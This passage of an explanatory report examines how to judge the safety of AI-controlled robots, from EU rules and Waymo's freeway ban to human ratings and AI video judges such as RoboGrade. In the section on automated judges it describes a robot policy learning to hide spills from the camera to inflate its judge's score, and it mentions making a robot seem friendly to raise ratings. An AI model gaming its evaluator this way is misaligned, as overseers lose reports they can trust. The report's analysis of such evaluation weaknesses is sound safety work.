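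The workshop is good evidence that regulators want judgement and measurements together, but weaker evidence about how they would weigh the two. Abeywickrama and colleagues list what participants wanted without ranking it, and nobody had to decide what to do with a robot that had excellent test results and a poor hazard analysis. Inspection robots also mostly work away from the public, so the participants had less reason to discuss people who are frail or confused.

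### When EU law requires an outside assessor

Manufacturers assess most machines sold in the European Union themselves. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) makes an exception for some machines whose safety depends on machine learning. As adopted and corrected in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006.

Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists the products that a notified body must always assess. A notified body is an outside organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out assessments. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in, but only in respect of those systems. The notified body can examine the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each machine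 individually. Following a published standard lets a manufacturer avoid this assessment for products in Part B of the annex, but not for those in Part A.

Whether the tea robot needs a notified body therefore depends on how its engineers built it. If a learned vision system decides when a person is too close and stops the arm, that system performs a safety function and could fall under Part A. If the learned policy only plans the movements, and a conventional controller stops the arm whenever the force passes a fixed limit, the manufacturer can probably assess the robot itself. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is arguable whether the term covers a model that stopped learning before the robot went on sale.

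Separating AI from safety systems, as the Manchester participants wanted, can thus also exempt a manufacturer from the outside assessment. That makes sense for hazards the conventional controller can handle, such as a hard contact. But no force limit will prevent the robot from giving ordinary tea to a resident who needs it thickened, and with this design no outside expert would have to consider that hazard. The manufacturer's own risk assessment must still cover it, along with hazards that could arise later as the robot's behaviour evolves in the ways the manufacturer intends.

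### Hazards outside the robot

Experts can also consider the people and routines around the robot. Preston and colleagues argue that safety assurance too often focuses on technical criteria such as overall performance metrics. In their example from intensive care, an autonomous machine may do its own task perfectly, but it takes nurses away from the bedside by taking over some of their work.

The same could happen with the tea robot. A carer who brings a cup of tea also notices that a resident is confused this afternoon, or that yesterday's cup is still full. When the robot takes over the tea round, nobody may notice these signs until the resident is badly dehydrated, and the robot's record would still show that every handover succeeded.

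To find out how often developers look for problems like this, Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects from a York research programme on the safety of autonomous systems. The projects covered hospitals, ships, mines, farms and other settings. Only one, on an AI system for the Welsh Ambulance Service, applied a method for understanding the wider work system. Its researchers used observations and interviews to study the people, tasks, tools, organisation, physical surroundings and external environment that the AI would join.

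A project on robots that help fruit pickers was more typical. Its team listed hazards and gave each a severity score, but Preston and colleagues couldn't tell whether the team had considered the whole system. The team may therefore have missed some hazards, and the scores cover only the ones it listed.

The review shows that this kind of study is rare, at least in one programme, but not that the other 21 projects were less safe without one. Preston and colleagues identify hazards that a team could have missed rather than actual accidents, and several of the projects were research on a single component, where a full study of the workplace might have been premature. Preston and colleagues are also developing an assurance framework of the kind they recommend. Still, better sensors can't close the gap they describe, because the harm happens in parts of the home where the robot isn't.

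### Why a good average may not be enough

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that it is not enough for an automated vehicle to cause no more harm overall than human drivers would, a result engineers call a positive risk balance. Their argument would also apply to a robot that injures fewer people than the staff did, even if all the measurements are in and cover the right hazards. Many people would approve the robot on the basis of those measurements alone.

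Their most important reason is that an average can hide a transfer of risk. For example, staff serving tea in a chain of care homes might cause 100 burns a year, ten of them to residents with dementia. After the chain buys robots, the total might fall to 40, with 25 of those burns to residents with dementia. The average has improved by 60%, but the people least able to protect themselves are burned two and a half times as often. Whether that is acceptable is an ethical question that can't be settled from the total alone.

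Another reason for expert judgement is that a good record doesn't excuse negligence. A driver who has gone 30 years without an accident is still at fault for speeding through a red light. Koopman and Widen want the same principle to apply to a computer driver, which must avoid negligent behaviour as well as be safe on average. They also want it to conform to industry safety standards, meet regulatory requirements on particular risks, and address questions of ethics and equity. A vehicle would have to satisfy all of these criteria at once. Koopman (2025) describes safety in general as satisfying several constraints rather than optimising a single risk figure.

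Measurement is still necessary, because the chain of homes can discover the transfer of risk only by counting burns separately for each group. The argument is that people have to set the criteria, and that exceeding one criterion can't make up for failing another.

The drawback of this position is that each added criterion could lead a panel to reject a robot that would reduce harm overall. If the robots cut burns from 100 to 40 a year but raised them among residents with dementia from 10 to 11, a panel that applied the criteria strictly would reject the robots, and 60 more people would get burned each year. A sensible panel would probably keep the robots and have carers serve the residents with dementia. The ability to find such solutions is one of the better arguments for having a panel.

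### Waymo's record and California's freeway ban

A dispute over driverless taxis in November 2026 tested these arguments at full scale. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had an unusually large safety record by then. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Waymo found 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians. It put the overall difference at 841 injury-causing crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

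Outside researchers found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police. Across four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile, as Safe Home Alabama (2026) reported. The reduction varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies and human drivers report crashes differently, so experts had to adjust the data before comparing the two.

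Waymo's cars kept driving into roadworks. In June 2026, the company recalled the software in nearly 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while workers cleared debris (Inquisitr, 2026, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*).

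On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in California, although none of the construction-zone incidents had caused a collision or an injury. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered active construction zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

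The 82% figure is compatible with the ban because it averages over all kinds of driving. Driving near road workers behind a line of cones makes up a tiny part of the 270 million miles, so the cars could be very dangerous to those workers without changing the average much. The absence of injuries is also weak evidence of safety. If the 13 incidents and the three cars on Route 101 count as 16 independent intrusions, a record of no collisions is still compatible with a 17% chance of a collision each time. Three cars entering the same closure aren't really independent, so the evidence is even weaker than that.

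The DMV also had reasons to give these incidents more weight than their number alone would warrant. They happened after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. And a fault in shared software can affect every car in the fleet, unlike one human driver's misreading of a sign. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven in the past.

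The experts' verdict applied to only part of Waymo's service. Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. Rules that took effect that month let it restrict a fleet by road type, area, weather or hours of operation, as the California State Assembly paper explains. Waymo's cars could therefore continue on ordinary streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. A care home could similarly let the tea robot serve only cold drinks until its manufacturer fixes the handover.

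This case also partly supports measurement. A computer can count entries into closed lanes, and the DMV relied on a count of sorts, so the missing metric is now easy to define. The officials decided that these events mattered although nobody had been hurt, and that a few more after a software fix were too many. But the reasons they gave KQED didn't include how many construction zones the cars had passed through correctly, or how often human drivers make the same mistake. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether another regulator would have set the same threshold.

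A more serious objection is that judging by vivid incidents can lead to more deaths. People shared a video of the car and the highway patrol widely on social media, but crashes that are prevented leave no footage to share. Around 40,000 Americans die in vehicle collisions every year. If driverless cars could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year's delay in reaching that point would mean 4,000 more deaths, and none of the victims' families would know that a regulator's caution had played a part.

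The freeway ban also causes some injuries. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. Some passengers will now hire a human driver for the trip to the airport, and others will ride for longer on streets with pedestrians and junctions. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the lost safety benefit is probably smaller than Waymo's figure, but officials should still weigh it against the injuries that the ban prevents among road workers.

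That comparison may not favour Waymo. A car that hits a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people at once, and the company may be able to fix the fault in months. If it does, keeping the cars off freeways until then would do limited harm. To get its cars back on freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and officials will then have to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

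## The case for ratings by people who watch or meet the robot

Many researchers in human-robot interaction want to give more say to the people who will be near the robot, such as workers on a freeway where Waymo's cars drive or a resident served by the tea robot. The officials and engineers who assess these robots won't be in that position. The researchers argue that people notice things nobody has turned into a metric, such as a robot hesitating, crowding someone or fumbling with a cup. They also argue that people who share a room with a robot have standing to judge it. A resident who dreads the tea round is already worse off, even if the robot never touches her, and she is the best judge of how she feels.

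People's ratings can be used alongside instrument measurements. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) recommends checking success and collision rates first, to confirm that the robot is safe enough to test around volunteers. But it says researchers can determine how socially a robot behaves only from people's reactions, using surveys or metrics learned from human data.

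Researchers who compare robot policies have come to rely on people's opinions because a general-purpose robot might attempt thousands of tasks, and writing a success rule for each one is impractical. A person can watch two robots try the same task and pick the better one without any rule.

### Questionnaires, observers and blind comparisons

The best-known questionnaire is Godspeed, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Most of it is about how human-like, alive, likeable and intelligent a robot seems. For perceived safety, people rate their own emotional state on three five-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised.

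Godspeed's safety scale consists of three ratings of mood, which are weak evidence of safety. A resident may be agitated because her daughter is late, and a surprise can be pleasant. The scale also includes the word "quiescent", which few people use. Ho and MacDorman found in 2010 that several of Godspeed's other scales were strongly correlated, so people may have been reporting the same general impression on each.

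Some researchers ask people directly about safety. *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (Calvert, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which a robot arm handed bottles and a cube to 32 people, who then rated statements such as "I felt safe during the handover" from 1 to 7. The arm reached out along four different paths, one fitted to recordings of human handovers. The average rating for felt safety was between 6.44 and 6.59 for all four paths, and none of the ten questions produced a significant difference between them, although earlier work had suggested that people find human-like paths safer and more pleasant. Participants commonly said they couldn't tell the paths apart.

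This is a reason to be cautious about how fine a distinction people can draw. It doesn't show that they overlook danger, because there was no sign that any path was more dangerous than the others. The arm also took four seconds to reach out, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a handover between two people, so every path may have felt safe because the arm moved slowly.

Researchers can also show recordings to observers who never met the robot. This is cheaper and lets many people rate the same rollout, but someone watching on a laptop doesn't experience the robot's arm moving towards them.

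In a blind side-by-side comparison, a person watches two robots attempt the same task and chooses between them without knowing whose they are, so loyalty to a laboratory can't affect the choice. Choosing between two robots also avoids a problem with rating scales, where one person's 3 may be another's 4.

### Where ratings and measurements part

Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, collected both measurements and ratings of the same robot runs. They drove a small wheeled robot around a laboratory at the Politecnico di Torino, at up to 0.6 metres per second, while volunteers walked past it, crossed its path or deliberately got in its way. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked everyone to within millimetres. The team tested eight controllers, the programs that steer the robot, in eight scenarios with five repetitions each, for 320 runs in total.

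Thirty volunteers took part. Without knowing which controller was steering, they rated the robot from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- safety, meaning how well it avoided collisions, near-collisions and intrusions into personal space
- friendliness, meaning how well it followed social norms such as not cutting in front of people
- naturalness, meaning how smoothly it moved
- foresight, meaning how well it anticipated where people were going

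The robot reached its goal in 278 runs. In the other 42, it hit a person (7 runs), hit an object or wall (8), ran out of time (24) or had a navigation fault (3).

Ratings and measurements sometimes agreed. When one person walked towards the robot in a corridor, controllers that kept a greater average distance tended to get higher safety ratings. Even in this scenario, two controllers that kept almost the same distance (1.87 and 1.80 metres) scored 1.40 and 3.00 for safety. However, each score averages only five ratings, because each run had one volunteer.

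The two kinds of evidence differed more in more crowded scenes. In the "narrow turn", the robot had to enter a passage as someone came out of it. In the "mixed" scene, it crossed a room with three people. The table shows some of the results. DWA and MPPI are common methods of choosing a path, and the "social" version of DWA adds a penalty for disturbing people. SFM steers the robot as if people were pushing it away.

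| Scene | Controller | Runs completed | Average distance to nearest person | Safety rating | Naturalness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow turn | DWA | 5 of 5 | 0.36 m | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Narrow turn | Social DWA | 1 of 5 | 0.83 m | 3.62 | 1.00 |
| Narrow turn | MPPI | 3 of 5 | 0.50 m | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| Mixed | Social DWA | 5 of 5 | 0.53 m | 4.20 | 3.07 |
| Mixed | SFM | 2 of 5 | 0.78 m | 2.00 | 2.33 |

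In the narrow turn, social DWA kept the greatest distance from people of all eight controllers, yet every rater gave it the lowest possible score for naturalness. It tended to stop halfway round the corner just as the pedestrian appeared. MPPI came closer to people and failed two runs out of five but got the highest safety rating.

In the mixed scene, SFM kept the greatest average distance but got the lowest safety rating. The volunteers may have been right. SFM failed three of its five runs, and a robot can keep a large average distance while still coming much too close once. Measuring the closest approach would have tested their judgement more fairly.

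The clearest case of people noticing something that a metric didn't capture came when two people crossed the robot's path from the same side. The team measured smoothness by total change of heading. Social DWA and a social version of MPPI turned by similar amounts (3.4 and 3.8 radians), but they scored 1.30 and 3.70 for naturalness. Social DWA kept stopping and starting instead of swerving, so its heading hardly changed. The problem did show up in its average time to the goal, which was 23 seconds against 11. People noticed the stuttering without a metric designed to detect it, though an engineer could now write one.

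These differences are mostly tendencies. After the team corrected for the number of comparisons, the only statistically significant difference in the ratings was that social DWA scored lower for naturalness than two MPPI controllers in the narrow turn. Five runs per combination are too few to establish much more.

The same group had already looked for metrics that could replace people's ratings. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people animated overhead views of 24 robot runs. They sorted the runs into two groups by the people's ratings and then by 11 metrics, and compared the groupings on an index where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. The index was −0.04 with all 11 metrics and 0.54 with the best subset, which combined the robot's speed with measures of distance and disturbance.

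Some of this improvement is probably luck, because the team found the subset by trying all 2,047 possible combinations of metrics on the same 24 runs. Measures of distance did correlate with how friendly and unobtrusive the robot seemed, but smoothness was again hard to capture. Trepella and colleagues still regard human surveys as the gold standard for final validation, and suggest using metrics for preliminary screening.

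### RoboArena's blind comparisons

A tea robot has to handle objects as well as navigate. For tasks that involve handling objects, the largest experiment with human preferences is *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), in which laboratories at seven universities test each other's policies on the same model of robot arm.

An evaluator asks a central server for two policies, and the server picks them at random without revealing which they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, makes up a task such as putting a cup in a bowl, and runs both policies from the same starting position. They score each policy's progress from 0 to 100, then choose the one they preferred, by whatever standard they like, and explain the choice in their own words.

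In 11% of comparisons, the preference and the progress scores didn't match. This usually matters little for a leaderboard, but the written reasons are relevant to safety. In one comparison, both policies finished the job, but one seemed to drop the computer mouse it was carrying and had to pick it up again. In another, both put a cup on the table, and then one kept grabbing at it. The two policies in each comparison would get the same progress score, even though either fault could burn someone if the robot were handling a full cup of hot tea.

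In the first study, evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. After each comparison, they also ran and scored the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 rollouts and produced a reference ranking. RoboArena's ranking, based on the evaluators' preferences, matched the reference better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. However, the reference came from the same evaluators and tasks, which gave RoboArena an advantage.

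Preferences seem largely to follow ability. *MESA* (2026), a simulated benchmark, compared its success rates with RoboArena's scores and found broadly the same order of policies, except that two in the middle swapped places in one set of tests.

RoboArena has since grown to 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 rollouts, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), dated 17 July 2026. In June 2026, Pertsch reported evidence of manipulation and said that the organisers had taken steps to protect the benchmark (*Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, 2026). Some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies often didn't finish their assigned comparisons, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, and the leaderboard now flags policies with few results.

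Unfinished comparisons can make a ranking wrong even if every completed result is genuine. For example, an evaluator might recognise a favourite policy by its movements and abandon the comparisons it is losing. Blinding can't prevent this, but rules requiring evaluators to finish their assigned comparisons can.

*RoboColosseum* (2026), a newer benchmark that also uses paired comparisons, points out two other limits. RoboArena covers only one type of robot, and its evaluators choose their own scenes, which makes it hard to change one factor at a time. A care home that wanted to know whether dim light makes the handover worse would need a more controlled test.

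### From choices to a ranking

The usual way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy a score, written θ, and assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. To go from a preference to a gap, turn the formula round:

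θ_A − θ_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, the gap between their scores is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. If they also prefer B to C 75% of the time, A is 2 × ln 3 = ln 9 ahead of C, and the model predicts that people would prefer A to C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. With many policies, a computer finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Elo ratings, which chess players use, come from the same formula but change after every game.

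The basic model treats every comparison as if conditions were the same. In RoboArena, one evaluator may ask the robot to put a cup in a bowl and another may ask it to fold a towel, and comparing two policies on an impossible task doesn't show which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added to the model a difficulty for each of several hidden groups of tasks, and an adjustment for policies that are unusually good or bad at a particular group. They estimated all of these from the evaluators' choices alone. Their model's ranking matched the reference ranking better than the basic model's did.

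A ranking based on few comparisons can look more certain than it is. If people prefer A in 15 comparisons out of 20, the observed rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%, which corresponds to a gap in scores of 0.04 to 2.4. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, warn that Bradley-Terry rankings from limited data can have high error rates, and they mention RoboArena's method in particular. Their alternative runs more trials on the policies that are hardest to separate and leaves the order of two policies open until there is enough evidence. This limits the chance of an incorrect ranking to a level chosen in advance.

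The scores can't show whether a robot is safe enough, and more data won't change that. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the gaps between robots unchanged, so the scale has no zero point and no level that means "safe enough". If five robots all scald people, one of them still comes first. A care home could use the ranking to choose between two robots it had already found acceptable, but not to decide whether either of them was acceptable.

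RoboArena also checks safety separately from its ranking. Before a new policy joins the pool, a specially trained evaluator runs it in a few test scenes, ready to intervene if it is about to do something dangerous. The stated purpose is to protect the robots from damage.

### Feeling safe and being safe

Ratings of a single robot have a fixed scale, but critics say people respond to the robot's manner, which may be unrelated to whether it will hurt them.

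Some experimental evidence supports this. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 people talked and made decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid. The robot sometimes gave sensible advice and sometimes interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. It nodded, gestured and made eye contact with some participants but stayed still with others.

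The errors reduced people's trust whether or not the robot was expressive. When it was expressive, people with higher levels of the hormone oxytocin during the errors trusted it less and took its advice less often. Interrupting someone doesn't make Pepper more likely to hit them, so a safety rating given after one of these conversations could easily have dropped without any change in physical risk.

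People can also trust a robot too much, which is more dangerous. The University of York's *Assuring safety and social credibility* describes an experiment in which 30 people sat at a table doing sudoku and other puzzles while a robot interrupted to warn them of hazards. One version of the robot was polite and the other broke social norms. People tended to believe the polite robot more readily, and the robot's manner also seemed to affect whether they felt a need to check its assessment against their own experience. The evidence is weak, because the study was preliminary and the team didn't expect statistically significant differences. But if the effect is real, a polite robot with a faulty hazard detector could be more dangerous than a rude one with the same fault, because fewer people would check its assessments.

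Manufacturers could exploit this. Giving the tea robot a soft voice and a friendly nod is probably cheaper than shortening its stopping distance, and the nod might raise its ratings more. The incentive to do this would be even stronger if developers trained AI models on such ratings and then used the models to improve the robot.

Defenders of ratings accept that feeling safe is different from being safe, but they argue that how safe people feel affects how safe they are. A resident who is frightened of the arm may flinch as the cup arrives and knock it into her lap. Or she may step back and fall, which the contact sensor would not record, though a fall can be far worse for an 85-year-old than a bump from a gripper. Someone who trusts the robot too much might reach across the arm while it is still moving. A force test on a fixed dummy misses these risks because the dummy doesn't react to the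 robot.

The York team makes a similar argument about robots that give warnings. If people find the robot irritating, they may ignore its prompts or switch it off, which would make its safety functions useless. Bach and colleagues describe the opposite problem, over-reliance, in which people follow an AI system's suggestions even when those suggestions are wrong.

There is also evidence that a robot's manner changes how people move. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies in which people reached for an object sooner when the robot used its gaze to signal what it was doing. When a robot in another study deliberately held on to the object for a moment, people paid more attention to its head and were more likely to follow its suggestions. None of these results concerns fear or the number of injuries. They make the defenders' argument plausible but do not show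 how large the effect on physical risk would be.

If the argument is right, a high rating isn't always a good sign. A robot that often spills tea would be safer if people were wary of it. An assessor needs to know whether people's trust matches the robot's reliability, and can't learn this from ratings alone.

The argument from standing also implies that it matters who does the rating. The volunteers in RESONATE were 20 to 40 years old, and those who took bottles from Calvert and colleagues' robot arm were 19 to 28. RoboArena's evaluators work in robotics laboratories. None of them has the standing of a care-home resident, and they probably react differently to a robot too. Some residents with dementia couldn't fill in a questionnaire, so a carer would have to watch how they react when the robot comes near.

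## The case for letting AI models do the judging

A carer can watch how residents react to a few cups of tea, but not to all 14,600 that the robot would serve in a year. Supporting a claimed spill rate of one in 10,000 would require watching 30,000 handovers, which at a minute each would take one person 500 hours. Measuring how well two people's judgements agree would take another 500 hours, and the next update to the robot's policy would make much of that work out of date.

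An automated judge can assess every handover and apply the same rubric consistently. It can be useful even if it judges each handover less well than a person would. A perfect observer with time for 1% of the handovers will see about 1% of the dangerous ones, while a model that assesses them all and detects only a third of the dangerous ones will find about 33 times as many.

### From video to score

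Many automated judges are vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them. Each model received the robot's instruction, a checklist of subtasks and the video from every available camera. It had to report whether the robot finished the task, which subtasks the robot completed, which steps the robot retried, and what harmful events happened and when. If the robot failed, the model also had to report whether the robot could still have finished without help. A short program turned the answers into a score.

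Some models received 32 evenly spaced frames per camera instead of the whole video. In a one-minute clip, those frames are about two seconds apart. If the robot's elbow knocks someone and the contact lasts a fifth of a second, the chance that any frame shows it is only about one in ten.

Developers can use a general-purpose model as the judge without further training, or train a judge on human labels. Wan and colleagues describe several ways to collect the labels. People can choose the better of two clips, as RoboArena's evaluators do, and the judge learns to predict their choices. In reward sketching, a person draws a curve along a clip's timeline to show progress at each moment, from 0 for none to 1 for a finished task. Developers can use a small set of these curves to train a judge that scores every moment of a much larger collection of clips. Whether or not they train the judge themselves,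 developers also need human labels on clips it hasn't seen to find out how often it is wrong.

### Cheaper verdicts, weaker evidence

Wan and colleagues compare methods of judging robots on two properties. Availability is how cheap a verdict is, how early it arrives and how often a developer can ask for one. Credibility is how much a high score tells us about the task. They sort the methods by who or what supplies the judgement:

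| Source of judgement | Example for the tea robot | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A nurse watches a handover | Closest to what the task is for | Slow, costly and sometimes inconsistent |
| A written rule | A program checks the elbow's distance from a face | Cheap and repeatable | Depends on the rule and on knowing where everything is |
| A separate AI model | A vision-language model watches the video | Cheap across many different tasks | May fail on unfamiliar clips |
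| The robot's own AI | The policy's uncertainty about its next movement | Almost free, and available before the robot moves | Describes the policy, not the outcome |

They find that the more available these four sources are, the less credible they are, and call this "no free checker". The last row shows why. A policy can be completely confident while handing ordinary tea to the one resident who needs it thickened, because the handover looks like thousands of others that went well.

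The evidence for this trade-off is a pattern in the literature, since nobody has run all 150 or so methods on the same rollouts. The pattern also has exceptions. In a simulator, where a program can read every position exactly, a rule can be credible and still use few resources.

Researchers can check a judge by comparing its verdicts with a fixed set of human labels. They can also train a policy on the judge's scores and see whether the policy improves, but this is expensive and therefore rare. The most demanding check is to search for rollouts that the judge gets wrong.

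Training a policy on a judge's scores is a search of this sort, even if nobody intends it. Suppose developers reward the tea robot whenever the judge sees no spill, and the robot learns to hold the cup where its arm hides spills from the camera. The judge's average score might rise from 60 to 90. If the average score from other judges not used in training rises only from 60 to 66, their 6-point gain is 20% of the training judge's 30-point gain. Wan and colleagues recommend that developers report this ratio. They found no shared benchmark for how easily a robot can exploit different judges.

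Comparing an AI model's judgements with human labels is also an imperfect test, because researchers seldom report how often those labels are wrong. A single agreement rate also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed injuries, so the survey recommends reporting them separately.

### How RoboGrade scores a rollout

RoboGrade is one of the most detailed tests of whether AI models can judge more than whether a robot completed its task. It contains 2,301 videos of real robots from 23 sources, covering 15 types of robot. The robots completed the task in 58% of the videos. A third of all the videos include a harmful event, such as a collision, a drop or a spill.

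An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the first set of labels. It drew up a checklist of subtasks for each group of similar videos and used it to mark each robot's progress. In a separate pass, it listed harmful events and retries and judged whether the robot had finished. It could request close-ups or extra frames when a label was uncertain.

People then reviewed 756 videos in which the model was uncertain, its labels contradicted the original dataset's, or its two passes contradicted each other. They kept its task-completion label in 73.2% of these cases and its harm-severity label in 82.4%. They also checked 400 videos chosen at random from the rest, and changed nothing in 90% of them. Nobody reviewed the remaining 1,145. At the same rate, reviewers would change at least one label in about 115 of those.

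The labels produce a score from 0 to 5:

score = base − harm penalty − retry penalty − recovery penalty

The score starts at 5 if the robot completes the task, and otherwise at 4 times the fraction of subtasks it completes. Minor harm subtracts 0.5 and severe harm subtracts 2, but only the worst event counts. One or two retries subtract 0.5, and three or more subtract 1. A robot that fails the task loses another point if it could no longer finish without help. Any robot that makes some progress gets at least 1.

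One task was to place three rings, which makes six subtasks because the robot has to pick up and place each ring. If the robot drops the last ring within reach, picks it up again and finishes, it gets 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4. If it leaves the ring there, it has completed five of the six subtasks and gets 4 × 5/6 − 0.5 ≈ 2.83. If the ring rolls off the table, the harm is severe and the robot can't recover. The result is 4 × 5/6 − 2 − 1 ≈ 0.33, so the robot gets the minimum score of 1.

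These weights are better suited to tasks that involve handling rings than to tasks that involve helping residents. Contact that the robot initiates with a person counts as severe harm, which deducts 2 points, so a tea robot that hits someone in the face and then completes the handover would get 5 − 2 = 3. A robot that stops harmlessly after half of the subtasks would get only 2. Navasardyan and colleagues accept that safety-critical uses may need different weights. They also don't score whether an instruction was safe to carry out, so a robot that carried out a dangerous instruction perfectly would get 5.

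To compare the score with human preferences, two people each watched 200 pairs of videos without seeing any scores or labels. The score matched their choices 80% of the time on average, while the two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. If they had to pick a winner in every pair, chance agreement would be about 50%, and the kappas would be 0.60 and 0.76.

Part of the difference came from human error. When the researchers checked the disagreements, they found that the two people had sometimes missed brief retries or harmful events. This supports using a rubric, because a judge that has to list every harmful event is less likely to forget one while forming an overall impression.

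Agreement with preferences is also a poor test of how well a score accounts for danger. When RoboArena's evaluators called two successful rollouts equally good, the RoboGrade score gave a tie in only 35% of cases, mostly because it deducted points for retries and minor harm. A score that ignored both matched 83% of these ties. A developer who chose the score that best matched the evaluators' ties would therefore choose the one that ignored minor harm.

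The scoring rule worked better for choosing training data. In a simulation, the researchers trained a robot arm either on any successful demonstrations or on those with the highest scores. With the smallest training set, the arm caused harm in 40.1% of tests when trained on the ordinary demonstrations and 31.9% when trained on the high-scoring ones. With four times as much data, the difference shrank to about two percentage points. The experiment supports the scoring rule but didn't test AI judges, because the simulator calculated the scores from exact positions and forces.

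### What eleven AI judges missed

Navasardyan and colleagues then asked eleven other models to label all 2,301 videos. They left out OpenAI's models, which might have shared GPT-6.1 Sol's habits and so agreed with its labels too easily. The table shows the three best models and the weakest:

| Model | Task completion (balanced accuracy) | Harm severity (balanced accuracy) | Exact match with score | Average error (points out of 5) |
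|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.7% | 57.1% | 58.0% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 54.7% | 54.8% | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 84.2% | 51.9% | 51.8% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 51.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 1.71 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy in each category. For harm, the categories are none, minor and severe. A judge that always answered "no harm" would be right on about two thirds of these videos, but its balanced accuracy would be 33%, because it would get every minor and severe case wrong.

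Claude Opus 5.5 correctly labelled more than 93% of the harmless videos but only 34.1% (45 of 132) of those with severe harm. Recognising severe harm is more useful in a safety assessment than recognising that nothing happened.

Some of the 87 errors behind the 34.1% figure may be cases where Claude noticed the harm but gave the wrong time, because a model got no credit for spotting a harmful event if its timing was off by more than about three seconds. Also, 48 of the 132 videos came from one dataset, ARMBench, in which the severe harm is typically a package coming open or falling apart. Claude got nine of those 48 right, and its accuracy on the other 84 videos was about 43%.

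Adding more judges didn't help much. The five best models all got the same 63 severe cases wrong, and a vote among them was less accurate on harm than Claude alone. A care home that bought AI judges from three different companies could therefore find that all three make many of the same mistakes.

### Why ranking policies is easier

AI judges do much better at identifying which policy succeeds more often. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, built a world model, an AI model that generates video of what would happen if a robot made a given series of movements. They took six policies from RoboArena and 90 sessions for each. For every session, the world model generated a video from the opening image and the policy's movements. GPT-5 then judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

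The success rates from the generated videos correlated at 0.983 with the real ones and differed by 2.41 percentage points on average. The only flaw in the ranking was a tie between two policies whose real results were one success apart. With six policies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.84 to 0.998, so even the low end is a strong correlation. This agreement may not carry over to every world model, though. Wan and colleagues cite a judge whose accuracy differed by eight points between generated and recorded video.

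A judge can rank policies well even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose it mislabels one success in ten as a failure and one failure in ten as a success. If a policy's true success rate is s, the judge will report:

0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

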